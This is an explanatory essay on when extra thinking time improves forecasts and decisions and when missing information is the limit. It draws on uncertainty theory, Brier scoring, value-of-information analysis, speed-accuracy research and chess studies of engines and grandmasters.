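# Does more thinking time help when what is missing is information?

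## What is the difference between too little thinking and too little information?

Thinking time is the time or computation that a person, organisation or AI system spends on a problem before answering. More of it often helps, but how much depends on why the problem is hard. Nobody may have worked through what people already know, or the facts needed to solve it may be missing.

Two questions show the difference. Is the 40-digit number 10³⁹ + 3 prime? And will the Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress to regulate AI, become law by 30 June 2027?

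The first question contains all the information needed to answer it. The crudest method is to divide by every whole number up to the square root, a test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, trace to the ancient Greeks. For this number, that takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ divisions, or roughly a thousand years at a billion divisions a second, which is impractical but would eventually give the answer. Agrawal and colleagues proved that a far quicker method also always gives the right answer, in a number of steps that grows roughly as the 7.5th power of the number of digits. Other methods are faster in practice. According to *Primality record with ECPP*, the two phases of a proof for a number of 109,297 digits took 87 and 133 years of processor time, and the computing time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of digits. By that scaling, a 40-digit number would take a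 small fraction of a second.

Thinking about the bill also helps at first. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte were championing it, and that the Speaker of the House had signalled no action on AI before the election recess. Bills that Congress has not enacted by the end of its two-year term die, according to *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*, a University of Central Florida guide. If the bill has not been enacted when the present term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and get it through both chambers in under six months. Most bills fail anyway. Congress completed 275 of the 19,315 measures introduced in 2023 and 2024, or 1.4%, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. The current Congress has been slower still, with 79 of 14,273 enacted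 after its first 14½ months, according to TribLive.

Against that, Democrats take over both chambers in January, and voters want AI rules. A careful person could weigh all this in an afternoon, arrive at, say, 20%, and have little left to think about. Well-informed people still disagree. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a governance expert who expects "a lot of activity" and an outgoing congressman who doubts that Congress will ever turn against the industry. Nobody has voted on the new bill yet, and another month of thought without new information would not reveal how the votes will go.

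The difference matters for the dispute over AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI systems that think very fast could make that period short if research is limited mostly by too little thinking, but they will spend much of it waiting for experiments if those are the main limit.

### Three kinds of ignorance

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program it runs may still be unable to predict the output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, and thinking alone will never tell them how the coin landed. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which they have not yet worked out but could with enough thinking.

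The π case is the first kind of ignorance, in which consequences have not yet been worked out. This is usually called logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of reasoning agents, defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. Standard probability theory cannot represent it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and under the laws of probability it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. Unlike real reasoners, an ideal Bayesian reasoner has, in effect, finished all its thinking before it starts, so extra time does not help it. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities before it can finish the calculation (about 10% that some very distant digit is a 7, if no shortcut exists) and improves them as it runs, though they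 concede that it is too inefficient to use.

The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance of facts that exist but that the thinker has not found. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability, as for a coin toss, but could settle the question with a dictionary. For the Frontier Act, this kind would include uncertainty about any promises that party leaders have already made in private.

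Some missing facts do not exist yet, such as the result of a roll call next May. Uncertainty about them is usually called aleatory (or aleatoric), though the term fits less well here. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for randomness in the process itself, which no further information could reduce, short of knowing the state of every particle. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), which models forecasts of political events, uses it for relevant signals that are unavailable now and may turn up later. A vote in May fits the second definition but need not be random in the first, stricter sense.

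Most practical questions involve all three kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster predicting whether a bill will pass may know the congressional calendar and know that unfinished bills die, but if she has never put the two together, she has thought too little. She may also have missed a private deal because she searched too little. Neither more thinking nor more searching can tell her for certain how the vote will go. Machine-learning papers mostly divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric, which leaves no separate category for failing to connect known facts.

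### Irreducible relative to what?

Many textbooks define aleatory uncertainty as the irreducible part, but what counts as irreducible can depend on the model. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing about engineering risk, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. On this view, the label can change without any change in the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random in a model that ignores the microscopic details and deterministic in one that includes them. In fundamental physics, however, some randomness is part of the theory itself, and no richer model removes it.

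*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden fair coin fixes the answer at location 1. All the available data come from location 0, where every observation is a coin flip unrelated to the hidden one. A million more records from location 0 would not reduce the uncertainty about location 1, but a single observation at location 1 would remove it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty can be reduced always depends partly on how the data are obtained. Similarly, someone forecasting the Frontier Act may well learn nothing from another thousand opinion pieces but get the missing information from one frank talk with the Senate majority leader.

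Uncertainty caused by poor thinking can also be mistaken for irreducible uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a disagreement over the error that comes from choosing the wrong type of model. One school calls this error irreducible because even infinite data would not remove it unless the model changed. Another replies that a better model would remove it. Finding a better model is largely a matter of thought, so more thinking would reduce some of the uncertainty that the first school calls irreducible. Computing power further blurs the distinction between too little thinking and too little information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the unpredictable part of a dataset relative to a limit on the observer's computing time, so the same data can look like noise to an observer with little computing time and show structure to one with more.

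A claim that some uncertainty is irreducible is incomplete unless it specifies the evidence and the date. When the question is whether more thinking time would help, irreducible uncertainty is what would remain after perfect reasoning from all the evidence available at the time. Part of the uncertainty about the Frontier Act is irreducible in this sense in December 2026, even though anyone will be able to look up the answer on 1 July 2027.

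### Putting numbers on a forecast

Forecasters answer such questions with probabilities, and a single probability is hard to call right or wrong. The usual measure is therefore the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a forecaster gives the bill a 20% chance of passing. The score is 0.2² = 0.04 if it fails and 0.8² = 0.64 if it passes. Some studies instead add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, here "passes" and "fails", which gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the bill fails and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it passes. For yes-or-no questions, this second scale runs from 0 to 2 and always gives double the first, so a person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 on one and 0.5 on the other. This difference is easy to miss when comparing studies. *Scaling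 Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trains AI models on open questions, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, and uses an adapted score on which higher is better and wrong answers earn negative marks.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is 20% and announces q, their expected score is 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q², which is smallest when q is 0.2. Announcing 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while rounding down to zero gives 0.2.

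Calibration is a separate virtue. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner as calibrated if, of all the events to which it gives probability p, about a fraction p happen. A reasoner is poorly calibrated if events it rates at 30% happen 80% of the time. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who gave every measure in the 2023–24 Congress a 1.4% chance of completion would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set, with a seemingly excellent Brier score of about 0.014, but unable to tell a doomed bill from a certain one. Brier scores are informative mainly when forecasters have answered the same questions.

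### Four ways to spend extra time

Someone with another week to spend on a forecast can do four things with it:

1. **Reason further from the same evidence.** This means drawing out consequences, checking the arithmetic, or thinking of a scenario that the first attempt missed.
2. **Judge again and average.** The forecaster makes a fresh estimate, or several people each make one, and takes the mean. This brings in no new facts. It cancels noise, the random variation in judgments that is unrelated to the outcome, but it leaves any bias, or systematic error in one direction, that the estimates share.
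3. **Search** for facts that already exist.
4. **Wait for events**, so that facts which did not exist come into being.

A simple example from Satopää and colleagues helps show how much thinking and information each improve a forecast. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Their average Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, follow from the score's definition.

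| Forecaster | Forecast for two heads | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes an irrelevant toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50%, unrelated to the outcome | 0.250 |
| Believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
| Makes no errors, has seen neither toss | 25% | 0.188 |
| Makes no errors, has seen the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Has seen both tosses | 0% or 100% | 0 |

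Averaging the forecasts of many noisy forecasters, each following a different irrelevant toss, brings the combined forecast close to 25% and its score close to 0.188. Further reasoning can do the same for the biased forecaster if that forecaster already has grounds to think the coin is fair. Neither averaging nor further reasoning can bring the score below 0.188. A lower score requires seeing the first toss, and reaching zero requires waiting for the second if it has not happened yet.

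In AI systems, thinking time is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long they think before answering. Extra test-time compute can go to any of the first three uses, since a model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, average many answers, or run searches and read the results. The fourth use, waiting, is different because a search can give a model information that a person would have to wait for. Training fixes what the model has learned, so, as Chandak and colleagues note, later events lie in its future even if newspapers reported them months ago. Because live search engines can leak information from after the intended cutoff, they supplied only articles from a fixed news archive, published at least a month before each question's resolution date. The articles still brought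 large improvements.

Many studies of "thinking time" mix these uses, mainly because researchers measure it with a clock or, for AI, by counting the tokens (fragments of words) that a model produces. Neither measure shows what the person or model did with the time. A person who spends three more hours on the Frontier Act will probably read the news in that time, and if they return to it in March, they will also know what Congress did in January and February. An AI agent with web access may run more searches when it works for longer. If accuracy then rises, the researcher cannot tell how much of the gain came from thinking.

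A study can separate the effect of more thinking time from the effect of more information by holding the evidence fixed. Everyone gets the same material as of the same date, nobody may look anything up, and only the time varies. This makes the study less realistic, because one of the most useful results of thinking longer about a problem is an idea of what to look up.

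## What can more thinking achieve when the evidence is fixed?

Suppose a forecaster may think for as long as she likes but may not look anything up. Information theory puts a limit on how much she can gain. Write Y for the outcome, X for her evidence, and T for anything she derives from the evidence, such as a page of notes or a final probability. Then

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X).

I(Y; X) is the mutual information between the outcome Y and the evidence X, the average number of bits by which knowing the evidence reduces uncertainty about the outcome. By the data-processing inequality, nothing she derives from the evidence can carry more information about the outcome than the evidence does.

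*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, gives a short proof based on a rule for adding up information in stages. X and T together provide the same total information about Y whichever is learned first. Learning X first provides I(Y; X), and T then adds nothing because it came from X. Learning T first provides I(Y; T), and X may then add more. I(Y; X) is therefore at least as large as I(Y; T).

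In the earlier example of two coin tosses, a forecaster's uncertainty about whether both land heads starts at about 0.81 bits and averages 0.5 bits after seeing the first toss. The first toss therefore provides about 0.31 bits of information about the result, and studying it for a year would not yield any more.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) apply the inequality to language models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. When a model has no search tool, the evidence is the trained model itself. Everything it writes while reasoning comes from its training and the question, so neither reasoning longer nor sampling more answers can add information about the right answer. If the training data held no clue to somebody's birthday, the model's chance of naming the right date stays at about 1 in 365.

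Without search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on questions about hard-to-find facts did not change even when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. With search, a larger compute budget raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%, though some of that gain presumably came from finding more documents rather than thinking harder about them.

### Why real reasoners can still gain

The inequality includes all the information in the evidence, whether or not anyone can extract it. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) points out that it assumes a perfectly rational observer. An encrypted letter carries as much information as the plain text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to motivate a measure of only the information a reader can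 use with a given set of methods. Decrypting the letter raises usable information from roughly zero but does not change the classical quantity.

The gap can be very large for computer-generated random numbers. A pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the output holds at most 128 bits of uncertainty. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that nearly all of the million bits are unpredictable to an observer with realistic limits on computing time, provided that secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe. The paper's other example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules and games against itself. By the classical measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are both short.

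The paper defines a total for any dataset, which is the structure an observer can find within a time limit plus whatever still looks random. This total is never below the classical amount of information, and it never rises when the observer gets more time. Only an ideal reasoner is sure to reach that minimum, but real reasoners, who start above it, can use more time to get closer. The guarantee covers only the best method that fits within the time limit, so a particular person may still use the extra time badly.

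### The floor in numbers

A factory manager wants to know whether a supplier will deliver a part by Friday. Perfect reasoning from the contracts, emails and delivery records on her desk would give a probability of 70%. If she announces q instead, her expected Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

The 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, and it stays the same no matter how well she reasons. Thinking can remove only the other term, (q − 0.7)², which is the penalty for choosing a q other than 70%.

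Now suppose her judgment is noisy, and she says 50% or 90% at random, depending on which email she read last. Either answer is 20 points off, so her expected score is 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25. She would score the same by saying 50% to every question, so the noise cancels the entire benefit of her evidence.

Averaging n independent judgments like hers improves the expected score to 0.21 + 0.04/n, which is 0.23 for two judgments, 0.22 for four and 0.214 for ten. But if half the variance of the noise is common to all the judges, perhaps because they all read the same misleading email, the expected score cannot get below 0.23 however many judges there are.

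A phone call to the supplier would do something that no amount of averaging can. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the part has already left the warehouse, in which case the probability of delivery by Friday rises to 90%. Otherwise it falls to 40%. (The average is still 70%, as it must be if 70% was right in the first place.) The floor after the call is

0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.15.

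Perfect reasoning improves the noisy manager's score from 0.25 to 0.21, and making the call then improves it to 0.15. If she makes the call but her reasoning stays as noisy as before, she scores 0.19, which is better than the 0.21 she would get from perfect reasoning without the call.

These are averages, and we can learn very little from a single delivery. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the part arrives and 0.49 if it does not. It would take about 84 independent questions like this one for the gap between 0.25 and 0.21 to be twice its standard error. A study with 20 or 30 questions could easily miss a real benefit from thinking, or find one that does not exist.

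### When is another hour worth it?

Whether the manager should call depends on what she will do with the answer. Suppose a late part would cost the factory $100,000, and ordering a backup today for $20,000 would prevent that loss. With a 30% chance of delay, going without a backup costs $30,000 on average, so she orders one. Now suppose she calls first, with a 60% chance of hearing that the part has shipped. If it has, the expected cost of going without a backup falls to $10,000, and she doesn't order one. If it hasn't, she orders the backup. Her average cost is then 0.6 × $10,000 + 0.4 × $20,000 = $14,000, down from $20,000, so the call is worth $6,000.

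This is the value of information, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out in 1966. It can be zero even when the information is good. If the backup cost only $5,000, the manager would order it whatever the supplier told her, so the call would be worth nothing, even though it would improve her forecast exactly as much as before. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that the value of a step is exactly the mutual information it provides if the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. But when the task is to choose between actions, the step that yields the most information can be close to worthless.

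The value of computation is the same idea applied to thinking. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson took the idea from Howard's theory in 1968, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Good also distinguished "Type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from "Type II", which takes them into account. In later work, published up to 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as a sequence of decisions about what to compute next and tried the method on the board game Othello.

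The same arithmetic applies to the noisy manager. When she says 90%, she skips a backup she should order, and her true expected cost is $30,000 instead of $20,000. This happens half the time, so her noise costs $5,000 on average. Further thought about the same documents can't be worth more than that. Suppose she commits in advance to buying some number of independent judgments and acting on their mean. A second judgment cuts the chance of the mistake from a half to a quarter, which saves $2,500. A third cuts it to an eighth, which saves another $1,250. If each judgment costs $2,000 in staff time, she should commit to two.

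The general rule is to keep thinking until the expected benefit of the next step no longer justifies the time and effort it takes. Tuisov states more exactly that thinking should stop when no available computation has a positive net value, counting the later steps it makes possible. Hay and colleagues point out that looking only one step ahead tends to end deliberation too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. For example, a lawyer might find that no single clause is a reason to reject a contract, but that two clauses together are.

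Hay and colleagues also prove that the number of steps an optimal thinker takes is, on average, at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Knowing for certain whether the part will arrive would cut the manager's average cost from $20,000 to $6,000, a gain of $14,000, so at $2,000 a step she should take no more than seven steps on average. Individual cases can run longer, because the results may keep returning to a tie.

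Following the rule exactly is usually impractical. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) that choosing which deliberation and information gathering to do is computationally hard, even in basic settings. Some special cases are easier. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) summarises work by Hammar and colleagues, who treat a model's repeated revision of its own answer as a stopping problem and find that the threshold for stopping is the same however many rounds remain.

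Some AI models do not follow even a rough version of the rule. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with the points for each question visible and one token budget for the whole exam. When the researchers assigned points at random, the correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it was only 0.00 to 0.11. The order of the questions mattered more. In the longest exams, later questions tended to get fewer tokens (a correlation of −0.48), and the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth the most points. The five smaller models had at most 32 billion parameters and the other two were versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the result may not carry over to the strongest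 current systems.

### How quality changes with time

To use the stopping rule, a thinker needs to estimate roughly how much another hour will help. A performance profile is a curve that shows how the quality of an answer changes with the time spent on it. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) reports one for a program that calculated medical probabilities from a network of 37 linked variables. The program produced an upper and a lower bound on the probability, and in a typical run the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. The first 36-second interval removed 50 percentage points of uncertainty about the program's eventual answer, the second removed 25, and the fifth removed only about 3.

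Many problems have diminishing returns of this kind, including some that thinking can solve completely. Problems limited by reasoning differ from those limited by information in the level at which the curve flattens. Suppose two forecasters start with an expected Brier score of 0.25, and each hour of thought halves the remaining error that thinking can remove. One is working on a mathematical question whose answer follows from known facts, and the other is the factory manager.

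| Hours of thought | Mathematical question | Delivery of the part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.213 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.210 |

On a graph, the mathematician's curve keeps falling toward zero, while the manager's falls slightly and then stays almost level just above 0.21. If she makes her phone call after eight hours, her curve immediately drops to about 0.15.

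Real profiles are often less smooth, which makes them easy to misread. Someone trying to factor the product of two 20-digit primes by dividing it by each smaller number in turn would see no progress for centuries and then get the whole answer at once. Until then, the curve would look like the manager's. So a flat stretch is weak evidence that a problem is limited by information, unless there is a separate reason to think the relevant facts are missing. One way to check is to try a different method on the same evidence.

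### Why slow choices can be less accurate

A performance profile is hard to measure just by recording how long people take over their decisions and how often they are right. Many laboratory experiments have found that slower choices are *less* accurate. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) shows that this is what to expect from people who use their time well.

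In their model, a person chooses between two options without knowing how good either one is. Noisy impressions of both keep coming in, and every moment of waiting carries the same penalty. A running total Z adds up the difference between the impressions, so it tends to drift towards the better option, with random fluctuations. The person stops and chooses once Z reaches a distance b(t) from zero in either direction, and this distance can change over time t.

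If an experimenter fixes the stopping time in advance, waiting longer improves accuracy, because the drift gradually outweighs the wobble. When the person decides when to stop, the odds that a choice made at time t is correct are

exp(δ b(t) / α²),

where δ is the true difference in value between the options and α measures how noisy the impressions are. For a given pair of options, then, accuracy depends only on how much evidence the person was demanding at the moment of choosing. If b(t) falls with time, later choices are worse.

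The amount of evidence required to choose, b(t), should fall over time. Someone who has looked at two flats for a month and still cannot tell which is better can infer that they are probably about equally good. Choosing the worse one would then do little harm, so it makes sense to settle for weaker evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the optimal b(t) eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

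They give a formula that approximates it, and an example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose waiting subtracts 0.05 per unit of time from the value the person gets, the noise and the spread of the person's prior beliefs are both 1, and the two options differ in value by 1. About 88% of the choices made at time 4 are correct, compared with 73% at time 9 and 62% at time 19. The person is behaving almost optimally throughout, and would do worse on average by deciding every case at time 4, because the evidence happened to be unclear in the cases still undecided by then.

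Two kinds of selection produce the pattern. For any pair of options, a person who gets a run of clear impressions has little to gain from waiting, so they choose quickly and are usually right. Clear impressions are also more common when the choice is easy, so quick decisions tend to be the easy ones. Averaged over many decisions, these effects always outweigh the benefit of more information later, provided that the person's prior beliefs are correct and each extra second of delay is equally undesirable. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to people who choose how to divide their attention between the options, and *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) finds a pattern consistent with it in chess.

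The assumptions matter because, if the cost of waiting can vary in any way over time, the theory is compatible with almost any relation between speed and accuracy. The pattern can also reverse in comparisons between people, since those who mind waiting more will answer sooner and make more mistakes. An earlier version of the work, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), adds that the pattern need not hold between different types of decision (people rightly spend longer choosing a flat than choosing lunch) and that experiments which reward speed find the usual pattern, in which slower answers are better. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) also warns against using response time alone to measure how hard a problem is.

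A negative correlation between thinking time and accuracy does not mean that thinking did harm. A forecaster who spent six hours on one question and ten minutes on another probably found the first one harder. The same applies to an AI model that decides how long to reason. To find out what extra time does, researchers have to set the time themselves, for example by giving different people the same question with randomly chosen time limits.

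### Hard decisions about unpredictable outcomes

More thinking can improve a decision even when it can no longer improve the forecast behind it. Suppose the factory manager has reached 70% and cannot call the supplier until Thursday, when it will be too late to order a backup in the normal way. After another hour of thought, she asks the backup firm to hold a part for her. It agrees to do so for $3,000, and she can buy the part on Thursday for the usual $20,000 if she needs it. This lowers her expected cost from $20,000 to $17,000 without changing her forecast for Friday. The $17,000 is the fee plus the $14,000 she would pay on average for the part, now that she can call the supplier before deciding whether to buy it.

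A decision can also be hard because there are so many options. A driver with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Nobody can predict where tomorrow's traffic jams will be, but some routes are much less affected by jams than others, and finding a good one takes a lot of computation.

Horvitz and colleagues describe a case in which the hard part is working out a probability. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and she may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If she is in respiratory failure and doctors do not put her on a ventilator, she may go into cardiac arrest, but a ventilator she does not need could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. The best decision is to ventilate if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake would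 be.

Calculating that probability from her symptoms and a large network of medical knowledge can take a lot of computing, because the time needed by known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The answer might be 45%, which would leave her doctors almost as unsure of her condition as they would be at 50%. But if the threshold is 20%, it matters a lot whether the answer is 45% or 15%.

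She may also get worse while the computer is working. Horvitz and colleagues therefore had their program weigh the expected benefit of further calculation against the harm of delay, and found that it could reach a decision well before it had finished calculating. For example, once the program has narrowed the probability to between 30% and 55%, the whole range is above the 20% threshold, so the doctors should start the ventilator.

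## How do returns to thinking time compare in chess and in games with hidden information?

Chess is close to a pure test of thinking. Both players see the whole board, nothing depends on chance, and a player with unlimited time could in principle work out the best move in any position. In poker and the chess variant Fog of War, players also lack facts that they can't work out by thinking. Programs play all of these games, and researchers can set exactly how long a program thinks, so games provide some of the cleanest measurements of how much extra thinking time helps.

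The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to a particular pool of opponents. Conversely, a player who scores a fraction s in a match is ahead by 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) points, so a score of 53% against an opponent rated 3,230 implies a rating of about 3,251.

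### A chess program with and without search

That last figure comes from a program described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026). Braun trained a small neural network for two and a half days on games against itself, which cost $43 in computer rental. Given a position, the network immediately outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play the move with the highest probability, much as a person might play on first impressions.

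It can also search. In each search, the program follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and uses it to revise the value of the moves that led there. At every step along the line it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is how well the move has done in the search so far, P is the network's first impression of it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked. The second favours moves that look promising but have had little attention. Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network may like it at first, but search can turn up a dangerous reply, after which the program spends more of its effort on a safer move.

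Braun tested the finished program in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a much stronger conventional chess engine limited to fixed amounts of computation.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain on the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

The same network gained almost 1,600 points from thinking time alone. Half of that came from the first 100 searches. The last 90,000 searches added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling, which is still enough to score 56% against a copy with half as many searches.

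The true gain from the last step could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 200 points, because each rating has a margin of error of about 50. Braun also ran 16 lines of search at once at the largest budget and four at the second largest. Lines that run at the same time cannot use each other's results, so the table may slightly understate what the extra searches could have achieved.

Some of the flattening comes from chess itself. Against closely matched opponents, the program drew 18 games out of 100 when it made 100 searches per move and 56 when it made 100,000. Strong players make fewer mistakes for their opponents to exploit, and nobody can beat a perfect player from an even position, so the gains from more thinking time must eventually shrink to nothing even though chess hides no information.

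Playing strength also depends on how much the program has learned before it starts searching. Braun trained a second network, about a thirteenth of the size, to imitate the first. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873, slightly below the full network's result with 1,000. A hundred times as many searches roughly made up for the small network's worse initial estimates.

### People with more time on the clock

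For human players, the best evidence comes from events in which the organisers set the time limits. In 1998 and 1999, the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands added a blitz event, with about 7.5 seconds per move, to its standard one, with about three minutes per move. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 104 pairs of games in which a grandmaster played the same opponent at both speeds. A chess program found a better move than the one played on 20% of moves in the standard games and 27% in blitz. The mistakes were also bigger in blitz, so the average loss per move rose from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse with less time.

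In standard games, the winners lost 0.15 of a pawn per move and the losers lost 0.39. The extra 0.18 per move that these grandmasters lost by playing blitz is about three-quarters of that difference.

An earlier comparison, by Chabris and Hearst in 2003, counted only serious blunders, generally moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. According to Gobet's reply to their paper, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, grandmasters made 5.02 of these per 1,000 moves with about three minutes a move and 6.85 with less than 30 seconds. They made 7.63 in blindfold games at the faster speed, in which they could not see the board, but this was not reliably different from the rate in fast games with a board.

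Chabris and Hearst called the effect of speed substantial, but Gobet argued that if looking ahead were the key to grandmaster play, cutting the time to a sixth should have increased blunders by far more than 36.5%. He took the result to support the view that experts mainly recognise familiar patterns. He also conceded that top players lose more games through accumulated small errors than through blunders, and Vidulich and Tsang's measure includes the small errors.

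The two studies agree more than this dispute suggests. In both, each halving of thinking time made errors roughly 13% to 15% worse. One study cut the time from three minutes to 7.5 seconds, a 24-fold cut or about 4.6 halvings, and the average loss per move nearly doubled. The other cut it from three minutes to 30 seconds, about 2.6 halvings. Whether that is a large effect depends on what a theory of expertise predicted, but it adds up quickly over several halvings.

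There was a similar argument about exhibition matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several strong opponents at once. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, published by Gobet and Herbert Simon in 1996, reported that he played only slightly below his usual strength, with a performance of 2,646 compared with his rating of 2,750. Vidulich and Tsang cite van Harreveld and colleagues, who pointed out that such a drop would have taken the best player in the world to about 60th place. Gobet later added four more matches, which raised the median performance to 2,682, though the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points.

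If playing six opponents at once left Kasparov a sixth of his normal time for each move, his performance fell by roughly 26 to 40 rating points for each halving of that time. This is a rough estimate from noisy results, but it is close to the 41 points that Braun's program gained from each doubling at the top of its range.

In a study by Burns that Vidulich and Tsang discuss, players' ranking in blitz tournaments accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their ranking by ordinary rating. This is another argument for intuition, but it is little evidence of how much thinking time helps, because players could all play worse in blitz and still be ranked in the same order.

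A laboratory experiment by Moxley and colleagues, also summarised by Vidulich and Tsang, comes closest to holding everything else fixed. Players thought aloud about a single position for up to five minutes, and a computer compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. The final choices were better for both strong and weaker players, even though they received no new information while they thought. The improvement was greatest in difficult positions, where the stronger players kept their first idea 22% of the time, compared with 73% in easy positions. The experiment could exaggerate the gain, because the first move someone mentions may not be the one they would have played if forced to move at once.

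### Within a game, the quick moves are better

These results seem to conflict with the largest recent study of professional players. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, examined more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional games and checked whether each move matched a strong chess engine's choice. The longer a player spent on a move, the less likely it was to match.

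The researchers compared moves by the same player within the same game and left out the first 15 moves, which players often know by heart. They also adjusted for the time left on the clock, the computation the engine needed to analyse the position, and the gap between the best and second-best moves, since each of these might make a move both slow and bad. Even then, an extra minute of thought was associated with a 1.8 percentage point lower chance of finding the best move in classical games, which give each player at least two hours. In blitz, where a minute is a large part of the game, an extra ten seconds was associated with a chance about nine points lower. When the researchers sorted each format's moves into ten equal groups from fastest to slowest, quality declined steadily across the groups, so the result does not depend on a few obvious moves that everyone plays instantly.

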